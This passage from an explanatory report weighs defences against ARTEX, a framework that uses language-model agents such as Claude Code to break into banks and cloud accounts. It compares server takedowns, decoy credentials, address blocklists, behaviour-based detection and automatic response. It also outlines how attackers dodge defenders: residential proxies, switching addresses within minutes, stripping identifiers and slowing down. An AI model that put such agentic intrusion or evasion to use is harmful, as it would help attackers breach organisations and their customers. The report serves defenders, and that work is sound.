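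Shutting down a server may also deprive investigators of evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files and Claude Code session histories in folders that the South Korean bank attacker had left open on the ARTEX server. If a hosting company had wiped that server as soon as it learned of the attack, researchers might never have known which models the attacker used. The attacker also had a second server, in Hong Kong, which The Korea Times describes as the main one. Disconnecting only the ARTEX server would have left the Hong Kong server running.

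Finding the right server can be difficult too. Cisco Talos has seen frameworks of this kind use residential proxies, services that send traffic through household internet connections. The victim then sees a household's IP address, and a complaint to that household's internet provider does not affect the server running the agents.

### Fixing the weaknesses that ARTEX exploits

ARTEX mostly exploits weaknesses that people already know how to fix. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, which sells cyber defences, told ABC News that "we know how to defend against this stuff". Britain's NCSC, which doesn't sell them, said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. It said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than older ones, but not novel.

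The NCSC's statement is an expert judgement about AI-assisted attacks in general, and it covers only the attacks the agency knew about. The ARTEX cases mostly support it. Crafty Falcon often got in through exposed test systems, which victims could have closed without understanding ARTEX, and it came back where victims had fixed only part of the problem.

Storm-0940's password guessing gives better evidence, because Microsoft measured what happened. Nearly 98% of the activity ran into a lockout, a defence much older than AI agents. Trying thousands of passwords a minute is of little use once the system stops accepting guesses. The group still gained lasting access at many organisations over the whole campaign.

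In the ConnectWise attack, the group had stolen credentials for an application that customers had already approved, so even customers with strong passwords and fully updated software could have been exposed. Customers could have limited the damage by giving the application fewer permissions, but a backup service needs broad access to work. ConnectWise was much better placed to stop the attack, and it did so by shutting down several services.

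#### A test with decoys

Tracebit's experiment comes closest to a controlled test of a defence against ARTEX. The agents reached an objective in 97% of runs without decoys and 26% of runs with decoys. The 26% figure combines the two models' results.

Decoys suit this kind of attacker because an agent that tries everything it finds is likely to set one off, whichever fork it belongs to. Tracebit's decoys, called canaries, are fake credentials or resources that no employee has any reason to touch, so any use of one is a strong sign of an intruder. But Tracebit sells decoys and designed the test itself, and the two models' results differed so much that testing a third could change the combined figure a lot. A company also has to respond to the alarm, and a test in a replica of a cloud account can't show how quickly a real security team would do that.

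### Lists of addresses and patterns of behaviour

After an attack, investigators usually share the internet addresses it came from so that other organisations can block them. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported on 6 October that South Korean authorities had found 33 such addresses. Blocking them that day would have protected a bank if the attacker had kept using them.

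Blocking addresses doesn't protect for long. ReversingLabs found that ARTEX's agents changed addresses within minutes when a defender blocked them. Servers also change hands, so an address that an attacker used in October may belong to an innocent business in December. Address lists are more useful for investigating past attacks. A bank can search its old records for the 33 addresses and may discover an intrusion it missed. Microsoft identified Storm-0940 in the ConnectWise attack partly by matching addresses.

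Lists of known malicious files are even less useful against ARTEX itself, because the program stays on the attacker's server. Victims may find other files the attacker placed on their systems, but those can differ between attacks.

Attackers' behaviour changes less because their goal requires much of it. An intruder who wants control of a company's cloud account has to find out who the administrators are, obtain their privileges and keep a way back in. Translating the menus or renaming the program doesn't change those steps. A defender who looks for a burst of directory searches followed by new application credentials can catch attacks by the Chinese original, the English translation, PentAGI or a person working by hand. A fork's developer could remove the internal identifiers that Huntress found in ARTEX attacks, but the agents would still have to explore the network.

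Attackers can make such behaviour harder to spot by slowing down, but speed is part of what makes ARTEX attractive. False alarms are a bigger problem. CrowdStrike already sees more detections from companies' own AI agents than from people, and a rule that flags anything working at machine speed will increasingly flag a company's own software.

#### Responding in time

Cisco Talos warns that these frameworks can work too fast for human operators to identify, assess and disrupt an attack in time. A defender may therefore have to let software disconnect a machine or suspend an account without waiting for approval. When that software is wrong, it locks an employee out or stops a service that customers need.

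Talos also recommends a well-tested response plan and says that AI can help defenders respond faster. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, published advice with Google Threat Intelligence Group on 30 October. In December, *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) presented similar priorities from an expert at the security company Arctic Wolf: detection, prevention and containment. All of this advice from vendors is sensible and draws on experience with real intrusions, but it doesn't show how many ARTEX attacks these measures stop.

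The flaws that Jungco's article describes might tempt a victim to break into the attacker's ARTEX installation. That would be a crime in many countries, and the server might belong to another victim whose machine the attacker had taken over.

### How the controls compare

| | Language models | Servers | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Model providers and resellers | Hosting companies, sometimes with police or courts | Each organisation and its suppliers |
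| How fast | At once, after identifying the account | Hours to weeks after a complaint | Minutes for automatic blocking, months for major repairs |
| What attackers can substitute | Another provider, a reseller, a stolen account or a downloaded model | Another rented or hijacked server | An easier victim or a different weakness |
| What authorised testers lose | Access, unless providers verify them | Servers, if hosts don't check first | Almost nothing |
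| Evidence against ARTEX | No published results | No published results | Microsoft's lockout figures and one small vendor test |

Defending targets has the best evidence, and it works whatever software the attacker chooses. Substitutes for ARTEX are easy to find. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of one of them, PentAGI, in November, though Shadowserver counted fewer. Poireault reports that some ARTEX operators already run several frameworks. Repairing a weakness stops both ARTEX and PentAGI from exploiting it, whereas a provider that learns to recognise ARTEX's requests may miss PentAGI's. Authorised testers also benefit, since their job is to find weaknesses for clients to repair.

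The drawback of repairing vulnerable systems is that thousands of organisations have to do it separately, and some will not. An attacker who can try hundreds of companies for a few hundred dollars needs only one with an old test server. Each repair protects the company that made it, but the agents may then attack another company instead.

Closing attackers' accounts and servers requires much less of potential victims. It would probably work best against beginners, who are likely to have one model account and one server and may not know how to replace them. Salt Typhoon and other state-backed groups can run their own models and hide their servers, so the organisations they target have to rely mainly on their own defences.

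Large suppliers can make up for some of what smaller organisations fail to do. Microsoft can change its cloud's default settings to require stronger logins or limit new applications' permissions, which would make a small lender safer even if it had never heard of ARTEX. Suppliers tend to introduce such changes slowly, partly because the changes can break older software that customers still depend on.
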